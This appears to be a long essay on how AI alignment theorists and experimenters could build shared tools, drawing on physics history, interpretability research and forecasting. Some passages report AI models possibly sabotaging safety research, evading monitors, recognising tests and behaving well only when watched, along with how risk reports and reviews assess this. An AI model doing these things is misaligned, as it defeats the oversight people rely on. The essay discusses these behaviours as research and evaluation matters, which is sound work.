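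Neither group could solve the central problem with its own methods. The engineers' circuit theory failed because microwaves are about as long as ordinary electrical components, so the energy radiates away instead of staying in the wires. The physicists knew that Maxwell's equations described the waves inside the hollow metal pipes that carry microwaves, but they could not solve the equations afresh for every slit, bend and partition.

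The theorist Julian Schwinger first derived practical rules from Maxwell's equations. He then adopted an old engineering technique, the equivalent circuit. Engineers replaced a complicated device, such as a loudspeaker, with an imaginary circuit of simple parts that had the same input and output. This works for an obstacle in a pipe because the complicated field around the obstacle dies away within a short distance. Farther off, only a simple wave remains, and the engineer only needs to know how the obstacle changes it.

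A single number, *b*, describes how a thin metal partition that absorbs no energy affects waves in a pipe. If the pipe is otherwise uniform, the partition reflects a fraction *b*²/(4 + *b*²) of the power, so a partition with a *b* of 2 reflects half. A physicist finds *b* by solving Maxwell's equations once for that shape. An engineer can then put *b* in a circuit diagram beside the other parts and do the rest with algebra.

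The physicists had supplied the quantities and the engineers the rules for combining them. Galison (1999), in *What can particle physicists count on?*, compares the quantities to vocabulary and the rules to grammar. The physicists still saw the circuit as shorthand for a field that filled the pipe, while the engineers saw it as a part to be connected to other parts. Galison argues that this was not translation, because the quantities and the hardware were new and neither side had words for them before the war.

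The exchange also changed theory. After the war Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, whose calculations kept giving infinite answers. He separated what experiments could measure from the high-energy detail they could not reach, and absorbed that detail into a few parameters, as he had done with the field around an obstacle. He credited the radar work for this approach. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who had worked on radar in Japan, reformulated the theory independently and also said radar had influenced him. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, never accepted the method.

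### Monte Carlo and the people in between

The second case began with nuclear weapons. Physicists at Los Alamos needed to know how neutrons spread through uranium or plutonium, but the equations were too hard to solve and they could not observe the inside of an exploding bomb. The hydrogen bomb was even harder to study because it involved temperatures of about a hundred million degrees. According to Galison's *Computer Simulations and the Trading Zone*, the physicists built an artificial world inside a computer and experimented on that instead.

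A Monte Carlo simulation follows one imaginary neutron at a time. At each collision, the program uses a random number and known probabilities to determine whether the neutron bounces off the nucleus, is absorbed or splits it. Averaging over thousands of these histories shows how the chain reaction develops.

Stanislaw Ulam and Nicholas Metropolis explained the idea in 1949 with solitaire. Nobody can calculate the chance of winning, but playing many games and counting the wins gives an estimate. They also described measuring the volume of a shape in twenty dimensions. Dividing each side of a surrounding cube into ten gives 10²⁰ cells, too many to check, but 10,000 random points are enough for an estimate. If half of them fall inside the shape, the estimate of the shape's share of the cube is typically off by about half a percentage point.

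The simulators took probabilities from the theorists, sampling theory from the statisticians, and the practice of repeating runs and estimating errors from the experimenters. The groups had to adjust their terms, including "random". John von Neumann generated his numbers by applying a fixed formula repeatedly. Alston Householder, a physicist at the Oak Ridge laboratory, asked how a formula could produce random numbers and held up work there until he had a reply. Von Neumann conceded that it could not, since a machine that stores ten digits must start repeating itself after at most 10¹⁰ numbers. He and Ulam were using "random" to mean random enough for the job.

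People went on disagreeing about what a simulation was. Some called it a kind of experiment, because no two runs came out the same. Others thought it represented nature better than equations did, because chance is fundamental to both simulations and nature. Galison (1999), in *Author's Response*, reports that neither theorists nor experimenters accepted simulation specialists as their own. A student could earn a doctorate in particle physics by simulating part of a detector that might never exist. David Gooding, reviewing Galison's book on this history, was not convinced that simulation was so new, since scientists had long manipulated representations of the world in thought experiments. But simulation specialists were a new profession, and both theorists and experimenters came to depend on them.

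Pronskikh (2020) argues that physicists must deliberately maintain the trading zones around simulation codes for as long as anyone needs the codes, or the knowledge will not be fully passed on.

### Coerced trade and interactional expertise

Harry Collins, Robert Evans and Michael Gorman sorted trading zones in 2007 by how much coercion they involve and by whether the groups' cultures merge. In an "enforced" zone, one side dictates the work and the other need not understand it, as with galley slaves. In a "subversive" zone, the stronger side's language gradually replaces the weaker side's. When both sides take part willingly, they may develop an interlanguage and eventually a new field, such as biochemistry. They may also stay separate in a "fractionated" zone, connected by an object both use or by people who can talk to both.

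This classification matters for alignment because an AI company that pays both groups could easily create an enforced or subversive zone. Theorists might adopt the experimenters' terms because most jobs are in experimental work, and stop raising questions they can't express in those terms, which would look like agreement. The radar laboratory avoided this, even though the physicists had far more prestige than the radio engineers, because the physicists could not design a working radar set without the engineers.

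Collins is mainly interested in the people who can talk to both sides. He calls their skill interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a specialty without being able to practise it. Collins, a sociologist, spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of those physicists answered the same questions about the field, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers were whose. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

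The questions involved no calculation, so passing the test shows that someone can follow a field's reasoning and judgement without its mathematics, but not that they could find a mistake in a proof. Galison understands interactional expertise as fluency in the simplified language that specialists use with outsiders and in informal talk. An alignment group could run Collins's test with little effort by having experimenters answer questions about agent foundations and asking theorists to spot the impostors. This would test understanding more strictly than Shah's summaries of Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky could correct those summaries, but they did not show whether Shah could answer a new question as Yudkowsky would.

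### How an interlanguage forms

Lenfle and Söderlund (2019), in *Large-Scale Innovative Projects as Temporary Trading Zones*, turned Galison's history into a model for managing projects. They argue that an interlanguage consists of planning tools and physical objects as well as words, and develops in five phases.

| Phase | What people do | At the radar laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Project creation | Set a goal and bring the specialists together | Physicists and engineers shared rooms laid out by radar component |
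| Expertise confrontation | Discover that their assumptions clash | Schwinger's first rules proved too complex for practical use |
| Interlanguage emergence | Try out new terms, metaphors and models | Equivalent circuits appeared |
| Interlanguage application | Use the terms routinely and refine them | Staff designed new devices with them |
| Interlanguage institutionalisation | Pass the language on to outsiders | The *Waveguide Handbook* published the circuits after the war |

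Their counterexample is the Time Projection Chamber, a particle detector that physicists developed between 1974 and 1985. Its specialists worked at scattered sites and never formed an interlanguage, and the project fell behind schedule. The project's manager wrote that next time they should "build a circus tent to house everyone".

Lenfle and Söderlund call the model exploratory and say that it rests on few cases. It comes largely from one case, the radar laboratory, and from the same account that suggested the theory, so that case cannot also serve as a test of it. The model is still useful for diagnosis. The 2021 MIRI conversations were mostly expertise confrontation, and the participants had no project to build that would have forced them to invent shared terms.

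### Thirty years of the solar neutrino problem

A good working language may still leave the main question open, as it did for the astrophysicist John Bahcall and the chemist Raymond Davis. Nuclear reactions in the Sun should produce huge numbers of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. Davis wanted to detect a few using a tank of chlorine-rich cleaning fluid, where a neutrino occasionally turns a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. In 1963 Bahcall calculated that this would happen about twenty times as often as people had thought, which made the experiment worth building. They published companion papers in 1964, and Davis installed some 600 tonnes of the fluid deep in a South Dakota gold mine.

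Bahcall and Davis could question each other's results without being able to do each other's work, because both reported the same quantity, the rate at which chlorine atoms capture neutrinos. Bahcall named its unit the SNU, or solar neutrino unit, equal to one capture per second for every 10³⁶ target atoms. He predicted the rate by combining a model of the Sun's interior with measurements of nuclear reactions. Davis measured it by flushing the argon out of the tank and counting its decays.

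In 1968 Bahcall and his colleagues predicted 7.5 SNU, give or take 3, and Davis's team reported at most 3. Some scientists suspected that Davis was losing argon atoms, so he put known amounts of argon into the tank and recovered them. Others suspected the solar model, partly because Bahcall's estimate had been about 40 SNU in 1964, before better data lowered it. Bahcall kept refining the model, but the gap remained. By 1998 the measurement was 2.56 SNU and the prediction was 7.7, which correspond to about half an argon atom and one and a half argon atoms a day in Davis's tank.

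Both men turned out to be right. The mistake was in an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption needed to get a testable prediction from a theory. Bahcall's prediction assumed that neutrinos stay the same type on their way to Earth. Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested in 1969 that neutrinos might change type. Davis's tank would then miss many of them, because it could detect only the electron type.

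The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada tested this with heavy water. Only electron neutrinos trigger one of the reactions in heavy water, while all three types trigger another equally. In 2002 the observatory's team reported 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second from the relevant solar reaction, and 5.09 million neutrinos of all types. The solar model predicted 5.05 million.

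On the scale used for the MIRI conversations, this dispute was clarified by 1968 but settled only in 2002. Bahcall and Davis's cooperation did not close the gap between prediction and measurement, and more conversation would not have either. But because they used the same unit, neither side could explain the gap away, and other physicists knew what a better detector had to measure. If Davis had reported only that he saw fewer neutrinos than expected, or Bahcall had kept his prediction vague, physicists would have had much less reason to build the Sudbury detector.

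### Doubts about the theory

The most obvious objection is that historians choose successful cases after the fact. Galison does mention failures, but nobody has counted how many attempts at trading zones succeed or compared them with similar groups that had none. In 2010 he asked why a limited shared language can settle some disputes but not others, and left the question open. Without an answer, someone planning a meeting of theorists and experimenters cannot use these histories to estimate its chances of success.

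In the best-known cases, the two groups also had a common product and someone to pay for it. During the Blitz, physicists and engineers had strong reason to set aside their differences over method. The mathematicians and string theorists had no such sponsor, which shows that trade can start without one, but they disagreed about a number, and one side had to be wrong. *Trading Plans* (Galison, 2013) describes how a common threat led duck hunters and conservationists to save a wetland near New York from developers, even though they disagreed about hunting and about nature. Alignment researchers also face a common threat, but they disagree about how serious it is and what would reduce it.

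Calling an equivalent circuit a pidgin does not help anyone calculate with it, so it is also fair to ask what the comparison with language explains. Galison replies that algebra and computer code are languages too, and that the comparison raises questions that are easy to miss when we use a word like "collaboration", such as what each side gave up. It has also produced one fairly specific conjecture. Some linguists think the weaker group tends to supply a pidgin's grammar and the stronger group its vocabulary, and Galison suspects the same happened with radar. He adds that the pattern may not be universal, and one case cannot show that it is. The theory is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for predicting what will happen.

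Researchers also move between theory and experiment more easily in alignment than in physics. Christiano and Irving both did influential experimental work before leading theory groups. When critics raised similar cases from the nineteenth century, Galison answered that his idea applies wherever clusters of practice are partly independent, even if one person takes part in both. On that view, a researcher who both proves theorems and trains models still has to work out how the two relate.

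People in a trading zone can also coordinate around a mistake. Galison says this kind of coordination doesn't guarantee progress toward the truth. Two groups could agree on a measure of "deception" in AI models, publish on it together for years, and both be wrong about whether it tracks anything dangerous.

### Safety cases as a place to trade

In late 2024 a group of AI safety researchers proposed building a trading zone around the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Regulators already require such arguments for nuclear reactors. In the United States, designers must show that a new reactor would suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Designers list what could go wrong, trace how each accident would unfold, and combine the probabilities. For example, if a pump fails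 once in ten years and two independent backups each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together about once in 100,000 years.

Engineers can do this because they know from physics and operating records how pumps and reactor cores behave. Researchers have no comparable science for predicting how often an advanced AI system would seek power or evade a monitor, or whether two safeguards would fail independently when the system is trying to defeat both. The proposal acknowledges that robust safety cases for sufficiently advanced systems are still hypothetical, and it aims to use the gaps to direct basic research.

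Experimenters would design the tests that support the safety case's claims, theorists would take its unsupported steps as research problems, and governments would turn the finished case into standards. The paper borrows the idea of "use-inspired basic research" from the political scientist Donald Stokes. His model was Louis Pasteur, who studied fundamental biology to solve practical problems of disease. The paper classes agent foundations as work that aims at safety but is hard for applied researchers to read, so it needs people to translate and condense it. A further problem with research from physics or neuroscience is that the researchers may not know it is relevant.

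One reader asked about "big science". The proposal's main example was radar, which governments had funded and directed in wartime. The reader thought that trading zones do not generally need that scale, but that developing safe advanced AI might. One author did not know the term, but said they were more optimistic about worlds with large-scale coordination among experts. They had not yet worked out what the relationship between governments, companies and universities should be. The question matters because the radar laboratory employed 3,900 people at the end of the war, while Resolution plans to have at most 80.

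The string theorists' example suggests that size matters less than having something definite to compare. A safety case is weaker than a radar set in this respect. If a radar failed to detect an aircraft, the physicist and the engineer both knew within minutes. A safety case for a powerful AI system could satisfy everyone and still be wrong, and the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe it was supposed to rule out. The paper also acknowledges that its use of the trading zone is unorthodox, because Galison developed the idea to describe the past and the paper uses it to plan future work.

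A whole safety case is also too large to do what *b* did for radar. That takes a quantity that theorists can derive from their assumptions and experimenters can measure on a real model. One candidate is how much more often a model breaks a rule when its context suggests that nobody is watching. A theorist could predict how that difference changes as the model gets better at planning, an experimenter could measure it across a series of models, and the safety case would state how large a difference is acceptable. The theorist and the experimenter would not have to agree on whether the model really has goals.

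## Objects that alignment theory and experiment already share

Mathematical theorists have given experimenters at least two things to measure inside a neural network. One is a geometric pattern that should form in a network that predicts its data as well as possible. The other is a number that describes how precisely training had to set the network's parameters. Theorists and experimenters each use these measurements for their own purposes. Sociologists call a model, measurement or document shared in this way a boundary object. A company's risk report can also be a boundary object, in which case the two groups share written claims instead of a measurement.

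### Belief states in a transformer

Computational mechanics began as the study of how predictable chaotic systems are. It treats a stream of data as the output of a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move.

A machine repeats a cycle of three steps, printing 0, then 1, then a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin toss. An observer who sees only the digits has to work out where in the cycle the machine is, and at first each position has a probability of one third. If the first digit is a 1, it came either from the step that always prints 1 or, half as likely, from the coin toss. The observer should now assign a probability of two thirds to the coin toss coming next and one third to the cycle starting again. If the next digit is also a 1, the observer knows it came from the coin toss, because no other step can print a 1 straight after another 1. The digit after that must be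 0.

These probabilities are the observer's belief state, which changes according to Bayes' rule. If *η* is the row of current probabilities, the new row is *ηT* divided by the sum of its entries. Each entry of the table *T* is the probability that the process, starting from a given state, emits the symbol just seen and moves to a given next state. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about which state the process is in. Before anyone trains a network, a theorist who knows the process can therefore plot every point that an ideal predictor would visit.

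Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for Mess3, a process with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. Its belief states, plotted as points, form an intricate fractal that a network is unlikely to match by accident. The team trained a transformer to predict the next letter and, for every possible input, recorded its residual stream, the running list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They paired each recording with the belief state an ideal observer would have after the same letters, then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of the 64 numbers that came closest to the three probabilities in that belief state.

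The weighted sums reproduced the fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, so a typical error was about 0.02 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. With 64 numbers to weight, a regression could fit a pattern that isn't there, so the team ran controls. A regression fitted to 20 percent of the data did about as well on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training, along with the network's predictions.

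The researchers used a second process to test whether the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in 36 belief states, and many of them give the same odds for the next bit, so a network trained only to predict the next bit might have merged them. Instead, distances between belief states in the network closely matched the theoretical distances, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Differences in next-bit odds gave an R² of only 0.31. The theory implies that a good predictor keeps these states apart, because merging them would make its predictions worse a few bits later. The pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activity of all the layers.

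Theorists learn from this that ordinary training can bring a network close to their ideal predictor. They also learn that the trained network stores its beliefs in a form that linear regression can read. The mathematics did not imply this, because a network can predict perfectly without storing its beliefs that way. Rick Goldstein, an entrant in a hackathon on the subject, built such a transformer by hand for the three-bit process. Experimenters get a case with a known right answer, which they seldom have because they usually search networks for "features" without an agreed definition of a feature.

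Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. A full belief state for natural language would not fit in the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it. They showed that the network contains the beliefs, but not how it updates them. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues partly explained the updating by tracing how a transformer's attention layers carry out a constrained version of it.

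One way to compress a belief is to track independent parts of the world separately, and *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that transformers do this. For example, five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states, so a single belief about all of them takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten in total.

Natural text is harder because nobody knows the process that generates it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in a language model's activity. A triangle alone is weak evidence of a mixture of beliefs, because three detectors that respond to three different kinds of context can also form one. The paper therefore also tests whether a position inside the shape predicts more than the best single detector does, and whether intervening on that position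 has the expected effect. Only one cluster of detectors had support from both tests, and the result is preliminary.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory also makes no predictions about sequences that a network did not see in training, so the study had to base its hypothesis about them on the design of transformers. The lack of predictions is a serious gap for safety, since the most dangerous situations are likely to be ones that training left out.

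### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Timaeus applies to neural networks, starts from the fact that a network can compute exactly the same function with many different parameter settings. Training lowers the loss, a measure of the network's errors. In classical statistics, the best setting is like the bottom of a bowl, where any change raises the loss, but in a neural network it is more like a point on a valley floor, where some parameters can change without affecting the loss.

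The local learning coefficient, written λ, measures how much room a model's parameters have to vary near a minimum of the loss. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) defines it through the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume falls roughly in proportion to ε to the power λ. Suppose a model has two parameters, *x* and *y*. If the loss is *x*² + *y*², the settings within ε form a disc, and cutting ε to a hundredth cuts the disc's area to a hundredth, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *x*², the settings form a strip whose width falls only to a tenth, so λ is ½. A loss that is quadratic in *d* parameters, like these, has a λ of *d*/2, so λ is roughly half the number of parameters that affect the loss. Very flat directions count for less. For example, a loss of *x*⁴ has a λ of only ¼.

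Sumio Watanabe, who founded the theory, proved that λ governs how a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions. Such a learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings instead of picking one. With *n* examples, it favours the region with the lowest value of *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the average loss per example. If an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a crude one but a λ 10 higher, the learner favours the crude solution until it has about 9,100 examples. Learning should therefore go through stages, from simple and inaccurate solutions to complex and accurate ones.

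Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters, so researchers use an estimate from *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), which relies on a random walk. The walk starts at the trained parameters and takes many small steps, each combining a push towards lower loss, a pull back to the start and random noise. The roomier the valley, the less the walk raises the loss. The average rise multiplied by *n*/log *n* is the estimate of λ. Deep linear networks provide a check because mathematicians know their exact λ, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found the estimates accurate in such networks with up to 100 million parameters.

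Experiments have found the predicted stages. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied tiny networks that compress several inputs into two numbers. During ordinary training, these networks moved from solutions with high loss and low λ to solutions with low loss and high λ, as the Bayesian theory implies. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ while they trained a small language model, and found distinct periods of change that coincided with changes in the model's abilities. The model first learned to predict common pairs of words, then longer phrases, and then to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Other researchers use λ to study grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get unseen examples right long after it has memorised its training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning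 Theory* (2026) treats grokking as a selection between basins of the loss.

The estimate can be wrong without an obvious sign. In the toy networks, too large a step sometimes made the random walk leave the solution under study for a better one, so the estimate described the wrong solution. Smaller steps help, but the walk then needs more of them, and the researchers had to choose the sizes by hand. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size varied by a factor of 300 across five experiments. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the walk converges, and that tuning it can take a lot of work when there is no known value to check against. The paper's algorithm always finds the exact answer, but only for polynomials in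 two variables.

It is also uncertain whether Watanabe's theorem applies to real training. Companies train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill and does not spread belief over all settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls it a central open question whether the same geometry predicts the solutions gradient descent finds. As recently as November 2026, *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) noted that theory supports the original, non-local coefficient only for Bayesian learning.

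Theorists can use measurements of λ as evidence on that question. Experimenters can use a sudden change in λ to decide when to stop training and look inside a model. They need other methods to identify what the model has learned, because λ is a single number. It might rise because the model has learned grammar or because it has learned to recognise a safety test.

### A risk report that outsiders read differently

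Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the risks from the company's models as of 15 July, including one kept for internal use. One part covers the risk that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe from inside an organisation, for example by sabotaging safety research or planting flaws in later models. Anthropic concluded that this risk was low and set out its argument as eight claims. The most important is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Several other claims depend on this one, because if a model cannot hide misbehaviour, not having seen any is good evidence that there is none.

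METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

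METR and Anthropic would therefore give the same answer about July's models but might not about later ones. An argument from limited ability gets weaker with every improvement, whereas an argument from good alignment might still hold after some of them. Because Anthropic published the steps of its argument, reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting much of the support for it. If it had published only the conclusion, nobody could have seen that the two organisations differ over what would justify the same conclusion about stronger models.

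METR's earlier reviews contain similar disagreements. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, also citing limited capabilities, but disagreed with Anthropic about misaligned reasoning that might have gone undetected. In a March 2026 review of the Claude Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was.

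An assessment's sensitivity, the share of misaligned models it catches, determines how reassuring a clean result is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, and an assessment that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 1 percent if the assessment catches 90 percent of misaligned models, but only to about 5 percent if it catches half. An experimenter can estimate sensitivity by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many the assessors find. A theorist might then ask whether planted misalignment resembles misalignment that arises on its own.

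METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. For the August report, METR had much greater access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

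The October review was lighter. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers can't check that judgement because they don't have the internal version.

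Neither organisation does agent foundations research, so this case shows how a shared document works but not that theorists would use one. Theorists would find questions to work on in it, though. Anthropic lists, among other limitations, that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A theorist could try to work out when to expect such changes, and an experimenter can use the reviews to see which measurements most need improving.

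### The objection that these are networks and not agents

An agent foundations researcher could accept all these results and still doubt that they matter. A transformer that predicts letters has no plans and no reason to resist correction. The learning coefficient applies to a fitted curve as well as to an agent. METR was reassured about Anthropic's models mostly because they were weak, and Altair declines to experiment on current models for a similar reason.

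The best defense of belief states is that a capable agent also has to predict, because it cannot see everything that matters and has to act on beliefs about the rest. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the geometry to agents that exchange information, and shows that each agent's belief state is a component of the whole group's belief state. This brings the theory closer to agency but leaves out goals. The geometry would not distinguish two agents that have identical beliefs but opposite goals.

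The learning coefficient is less directly related to a system's goals. Many theorists worry that training could produce a system that behaves well only because it expects people to be watching. Such a system could have the same training loss as an honest one. Singular learning theory addresses which solution a learner favors when several have equal loss, and *Patterning* (2026) explores how to use training data to influence what a network learns. But the theory implies that a Bayesian learner will favor the solution with the lower learning coefficient, and nobody has shown that this solution would be the honest one. The standard results also assume independent samples from a fixed source, whereas an agent's actions change the data it sees next.

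The objection is weakest against the risk report, because the models it covers already carry out tasks on their own inside Anthropic. The company could also defend the same claims again for each new model. Once a model is too capable for its limits to be reassuring, the other claims will have to support the conclusion on their own, and readers will be able to see whether they do. Tests of whether AI systems pursue coherent goals would address the objection more directly than any of these three objects.

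### When a computer can check the theorem

Theorems are becoming much easier to obtain. AI systems now write long proofs that a computer can check line by line. For example, Williams reported that Alpöge found such a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. If AI systems can do the same for theorems about agents, theorists and experimenters will have little reason to argue about whether a theorem holds, though they will still have to argue about whether its definitions fit any real system.

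A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions, but not that the thing defined as an "agent" resembles anything a company will train. Watanabe's theorem has the same limitation. One of its conditions is that the model be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Many networks break this condition because they use a component called a ReLU, whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, leaving a corner at zero. Rechecking the proof would not show how much the corner matters, but measurements on trained networks might.

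The theory behind belief states had a similar problem. The relevant theorem applies to recurrent networks, which carry a single memory forward from one symbol to the next. Shai and colleagues wrote that the theorem's implications for transformers were much less obvious, and they had to train transformers to find out.

Formal proofs can make it easier to argue about definitions. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, authors have to state every assumption. An experimenter can therefore read a theorem's conditions without following the proof, and try to test whether a network meets them. A theorist can also try many definitions with little effort. If an AI system could prove or refute a result under twenty definitions of an agent, the theorist would learn which assumptions the result depends on, and the experimenter would know which were worth testing.

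Altair's critic warned that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything. This problem could get worse, because AI systems may soon produce such mathematics much faster than anyone can test whether it applies. Resolution's view that a proof is worth a thousand experiments was easier to defend when proofs took years of human work. If proofs become easy to produce, researchers will be short of definitions that real networks satisfy, and theorists can't find those without experiments.

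## Finding a question whose answer would move both sides

Theorists and experimenters can agree on how to measure something and still expect the result to change nobody's mind. Ngo's proposed economics test for GPT-3 failed because Yudkowsky would have concluded nothing from it. Before anyone builds an experiment, the two sides need a shared crux, a question whose answer would change both sides' views. Teachers of reasoning have developed a kind of conversation for finding one, and forecasters have worked out how to score the questions it produces.

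### The double crux procedure

In a method called double crux, two people who disagree about a statement A look for a second statement B that they also disagree about. Each person must be willing to change their mind about A if they change their mind about B. Duncan Sabien, an instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, described the method in a 2016 essay.

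Sabien's example is a disagreement about whether pupils should wear school uniforms. One person favours uniforms because they think uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the other thinks this is wishful. If each would change their mind about uniforms on learning they were wrong about this effect, they can look for evidence of it instead of arguing about uniforms.

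Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence is enough, as when one person thinks a claim 60 percent likely and the other 90 percent.
2. Make it concrete. Define the terms, pick a specific case, and argue about actions where possible. "Should you have said hello to Steve yesterday?" is easier to answer than "Should you be more outgoing?"
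3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes alone and then compares lists, or both say aloud what it would take to make them stop believing A.
4. Check the candidate. Each person imagines B turning out true, then false, and notices any reluctance to change their mind about A.
5. Repeat, with B in the place of A, until the question is one that somebody can look up or test.

The method works only if both people accept that they might be wrong, assume good faith, think the question has an answer and want to know it. CFAR also advises them to write each statement down, so that neither can quietly change it. In double crux, people show each other their cruxes, the beliefs most worth attacking, which they would have a reason to hide from an opponent in an ordinary argument.

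Sabien counts it as success when both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled A. For example, both might agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not if they don't. On the scale used for the MIRI conversations, their dispute would be "clarified".

### How well double crux works

The evidence for double crux is thin. Sabien calls the chapter preliminary and says that the method "has yet to receive formal study". Teachers of the method have seen it resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff, who know the method and one another well. Patience and trust may explain those successes better than the five steps do. *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* observed that the technique had not spread beyond circles close to CFAR, and suggested that it might be too confusing to teach without many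 examples.

Dan, another member of CFAR, listed the disagreements where he expected double crux to be most useful, mainly practical choices facing people with similar goals, such as whether to revive an old discussion site or build a new one, or what two co-founders should have their company work on next. Theorists and experimenters in alignment also share a goal, but they disagree about what counts as evidence. If they keep asking what each crux depends on, they may reach that disagreement and find nothing further to test. Ngo and Yudkowsky ended up in roughly this position.

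A reader of Sabien's chapter described several people practising the method who argued about whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, though none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have opened a surgery textbook. A theorist and an experimenter could make the same mistake by spending an afternoon discussing their beliefs about neural networks when somebody has already published the relevant measurement.

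Strict cruxes are also rarer than the uniforms example suggests. If giving up B would make someone give up A, that person cannot consistently be more confident of A than of B. Suppose a theorist is 90 percent sure that present training methods will fail on superhuman systems, and names as a crux the claim that trained networks develop coherent goals, but is only 60 percent sure of that claim. If the claim were a strict crux, the theorist would have to accept at least a 40 percent chance that the methods will not fail, rather than 10 percent. The theorist must therefore have other reasons for pessimism. Most opinions on complicated subjects rest on several reasons in this way, so researchers need a way to score questions whose answers would only partly change someone's mind.

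### Two attempts to get forecasters to agree

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" estimated the main threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about world politics. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The institute rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but after four months neither group had moved the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

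Some readers blamed the tournament's design, suspecting that the superforecasters had not absorbed the arguments that AI was dangerous, or that the specialists had made them poorly. One participant admitted having mostly forgotten that smart people thought AI was overhyped, and having been unprepared to explain why it wasn't.

The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more contact. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that it recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction below 1 percent in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists likely to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them. The institute called this an adversarial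 collaboration, although the two sides made forecasts and ran no experiments.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum when a discussion turned combative. Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The institute turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for forecasts of about an hour.

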